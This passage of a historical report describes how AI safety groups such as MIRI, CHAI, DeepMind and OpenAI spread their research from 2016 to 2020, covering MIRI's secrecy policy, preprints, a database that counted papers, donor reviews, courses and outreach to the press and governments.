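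### Results that MIRI kept private

MIRI sometimes published at the same conferences. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford's *Annual Review 2016* describes a solution to a longstanding open problem in game theory that two MIRI researchers and Jan Leike presented at UAI. But much of MIRI's work came out as technical reports, preprints and posts on a research forum.

Nate Soares thought academic publishing was a poor fit for this work. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they used to be confused about something and were now slightly less confused. The clearer idea usually sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. He apologized for how poorly his own academic papers explained what had confused him.

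Late in 2018, MIRI made most of its new research private by default. Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares gave several reasons, one of which was that ideas about controlling AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics:

- Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the calculation faster, so publishing an idea like this would be safe.
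- Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can.

Soares could not tell in advance which of these MIRI's ideas would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

Soares also believed that openness was slowing MIRI down. Researchers who expected to publish avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first, decide later whether outsiders should see it, and spend less time explaining unfinished work. Soares compared this work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few equations. His point was that most scientists could wait for the equations.

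Research can be both too impractical to share and too dangerous to publish, because an idea can be useless to engineers now and important to them in ten years. The evidence that secrecy helped is weaker, since it consisted of the researchers' own impressions. Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less feedback, help outside researchers less and give donors less information for judging its work.

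The two organizations also disagreed about how ideas spread. Russell says CHAI promoted its model widely because "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored." Soares thought that ideas spread quickly once they are clear and that promoting them earlier does little good. He estimated that outreach and field-building already made up most of the world's research activity motivated by AI safety, so MIRI could contribute more by working directly on the problem. Both men could be right about their own work, since the assistance game was clear enough in 2016 for other researchers to modify, while MIRI did not think its newer ideas had reached that stage.

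### Preprints and famous laboratories

The industry labs published selectively at conferences. The 2017 paper on learning from comparisons appeared at NeurIPS, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, DeepMind's reward modeling proposal and OpenAI's first paper on adjusting language models with human preferences were preprints. The labs also explained their research on company blogs. Preprints have no length limit, reach readers immediately and can be influential without peer review. A White House report on AI mentioned *Concrete Problems* within months of its release.

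In a 2016 paper, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI described a way for people to interrupt certain reinforcement learning agents repeatedly without the agents learning from the interruptions. FHI counted more than a hundred media articles that mentioned the paper, and DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg pinned posts about it to their Twitter profiles. Much of the coverage was probably due to DeepMind's fame that year, and it does not show whether the method was better than CHAI's approach to the off switch.

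### Counting the papers

Two volunteers built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to find every technical or policy paper that 17 safety organizations produced from 2016 to 2020 in a traditional format, such as a conference paper, journal article or preprint. They asked the organizations for lists, searched the bibliographies of review articles, and collected about 360 items. CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI contributed the most technical research.

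The volunteers counted a paper for an organization if an author listed the organization as an affiliation or acknowledged its funding. They divided credit for a shared paper and its citations equally among the organizations. Citation totals differed greatly between organizations, but the volunteers warned against treating them as a measure of importance. Papers close to everyday machine learning have more potential readers and can dominate a ranking by citations. CHAI's choice of conferences would therefore tend to raise its citations even if its ideas were no better than anyone else's.

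The counts for the last two years show how much depends on format.

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional formats, the 17 organizations | 73 | 50 |
| Traditional formats, all organizations | 92 | 82 |
| With web posts included | 125 | 161 |

Most of the fall was in conference papers. The pandemic, a shift toward blog posts, or delays in reporting recent papers may have contributed, but the volunteers could not tell which. The data for MIRI are especially hard to interpret. Apart from some blog posts, its only entries for 2020 were papers that had circulated for years as preprints before appearing in a journal or conference, so they don't show what MIRI was working on that year.

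The rules for including a paper caused more trouble. The volunteers left out research that people would probably have done without any concern about transformative AI. A machine learning researcher objected that they had included one paper on making image classifiers more reliable, which had DeepMind co-authors, but left out another from the same year that had the same first author and four times as many citations. The researcher argued that judging motives had led them to rely on well-known names and overlook good work by junior PhD students. One volunteer replied that the consistent solution would be to remove many of DeepMind's papers too.

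Russell wanted assistance games to become ordinary AI research. If that happened, researchers with no interest in catastrophe would write about them, and this rule would also exclude many of their papers from the database. The volunteers tried to include work by researchers at institutions where talk of transformative AI would seem too strange, but admitted that they could recognize a safety paper more easily when it mentioned transformative AI.

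### What a donor could judge

*2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2020) was the fifth in a yearly series written to help donors compare these groups, since donors could not referee the research themselves. The reviews compare each organization's research with its budget. They give little weight to outreach, because its effects are hard to measure and to credit to any one group.

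In 2016 the reviewer wished CHAI luck but did not recommend donating. The center had more than $5 million and no track record, since the papers on its website seemed to predate it. By 2018 the reviewer found much of its work interesting and described it as far more applied than MIRI's, though some of it concerned issues unrelated to catastrophe. CHAI was the better fit for donors who thought advanced AI would grow out of current machine learning, and MIRI for those who thought superintelligent machines would raise problems that ordinary research would never solve. The reviewer did not know how to weigh one against the other.

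MIRI was hard to assess even before the change of policy. When the reviewer, Larks, asked about its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on its research forum. Outsiders could hardly evaluate these, so Larks decided to wait until they became papers. Larks nevertheless called MIRI "basically irreplaceable" to anyone who accepted its view of the situation, which was a long-shot bet. Nobody else seemed likely to do the same work.

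Secrecy made MIRI's work much harder to judge. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, compared with about $3 million at CHAI, but it had published almost nothing in 2018, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had valuable secret results or none. One reviewer suggested that large donors might inspect the private work and vouch for it. MIRI's earlier public work had helped it raise money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, largely because logical induction impressed one of the funder's own reviewers.

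The reviews also contain some of the criticism that a referee might offer. One reviewer questions the advice in the paper on silly rules that machines should learn which rules are silly. If agents can tell silly rules from important ones, enforcing a silly rule may no longer show that someone would enforce an important one.

These are still the opinions of one person, who had once interned at MIRI, had friends at several of the organizations and admitted not following all of MIRI's mathematics. They also contain little information about the industry labs. OpenAI reportedly had $1 billion in pledges in 2016, so it had little need to persuade small donors.

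### Students, guests and subscribers

CHAI did much to gain readers besides publishing papers, including teaching graduate courses. After the course of spring 2016, Russell and Critch taught one on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in fall 2018. In spring 2020, Russell taught a third, on the foundations of beneficial AI, with two philosophers and an economist. Russell says the courses drew several students into the center's work, among them Smitha Milli, first author of the obedience paper, and Jaime Fisac. In fall 2020, a record six new PhD students joined CHAI. Berkeley's admissions committee for AI had also noticed more applicants mentioning the center, though several CHAI investigators sat on it.

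The textbook could reach far more people than the courses. According to Russell, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, and a 2016 survey in *Nature* found it to be the most widely adopted textbook in computer science. The book was already successful before its fourth edition introduced the new model, so these figures do not show how many instructors assign the new material. But students who learn about the standard model and its risks from the same book may find the criticism less strange than people who have spent years optimizing fixed objectives.

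CHAI's yearly workshop was for people who were already interested. By the center's own count, it had 30 participants in 2017, 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online and nobody had to travel. CHAI chose them largely on the recommendation of earlier participants and added some newcomers each year. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That figure is high, but it relies on self-reports from a selected group, and CHAI doesn't describe the changes. The workshop also strengthened the existing small community, while the conference policy was meant to reach people outside it. CHAI evidently thought it needed both, since researchers with an unusual concern may give it up if they never meet others who share it.

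Rohin Shah's weekly Alignment Newsletter helped readers keep up with research scattered across conferences, preprint servers and forums. It summarized and commented on new work by CHAI and other groups around the world. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 email subscribers, a Mandarin edition and a team of 12, who had summarized almost 1,500 papers. Shah's own seven papers had 72 citations at that point. All these figures come from Russell, and subscribers did not necessarily read the summaries. Even so, Shah probably reached more people interested in AI safety through the newsletter than through his papers.

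### The press and governments

*Human Compatible* gave CHAI its widest general audience. Major newspapers in the United States and Britain reviewed or excerpted it, and four publications listed it among the best books of the year. Three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, praised it. One of them, Judea Pearl, said it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns." His statement is direct evidence that the book changed his mind about the danger, but not that he thought assistance games were the solution.

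Russell reached his largest audience with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film he created about autonomous weapons. He cites an estimate by the investor Jaan Tallinn that it had over 75 million views. The film did not explain the idea of machines that are uncertain what people want, but CHAI saw two connections with its own work. If governments could not restrict autonomous weapons, they might find it harder to restrict other dangerous AI. And if people lost control of an AI system, large numbers of computer-controlled weapons would make the consequences worse.

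Russell also advised officials at the United Nations, in the European Union and in several national governments, and Critch gave presentations for the prime minister's office in Singapore. CHAI hoped to help policymakers in China avoid an arms race that might lead to the release of unsafe systems. It invited 24 Chinese participants to its 2020 workshop, and a Mandarin edition of *Human Compatible* was due that October.

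This kind of outreach met with skepticism in the donor reviews, on the grounds that governments follow expert opinion on technical subjects, so useful policy has to wait until leading AI researchers agree. Campaigning for regulation before then could make researchers see safety as interference by outsiders, much as many scientists see opposition to genetically modified food. Russell ran less of this risk than most campaigners because many of those researchers had learned the subject from his textbook. It is unclear whether his advice had any effect. He lists dozens of offices and committees but doesn't name a law or decision that changed as a result. The most concrete contributions he mentions are written comments on a European checklist for trustworthy AI in 2019 and on American guidance for regulating AI in 2020.
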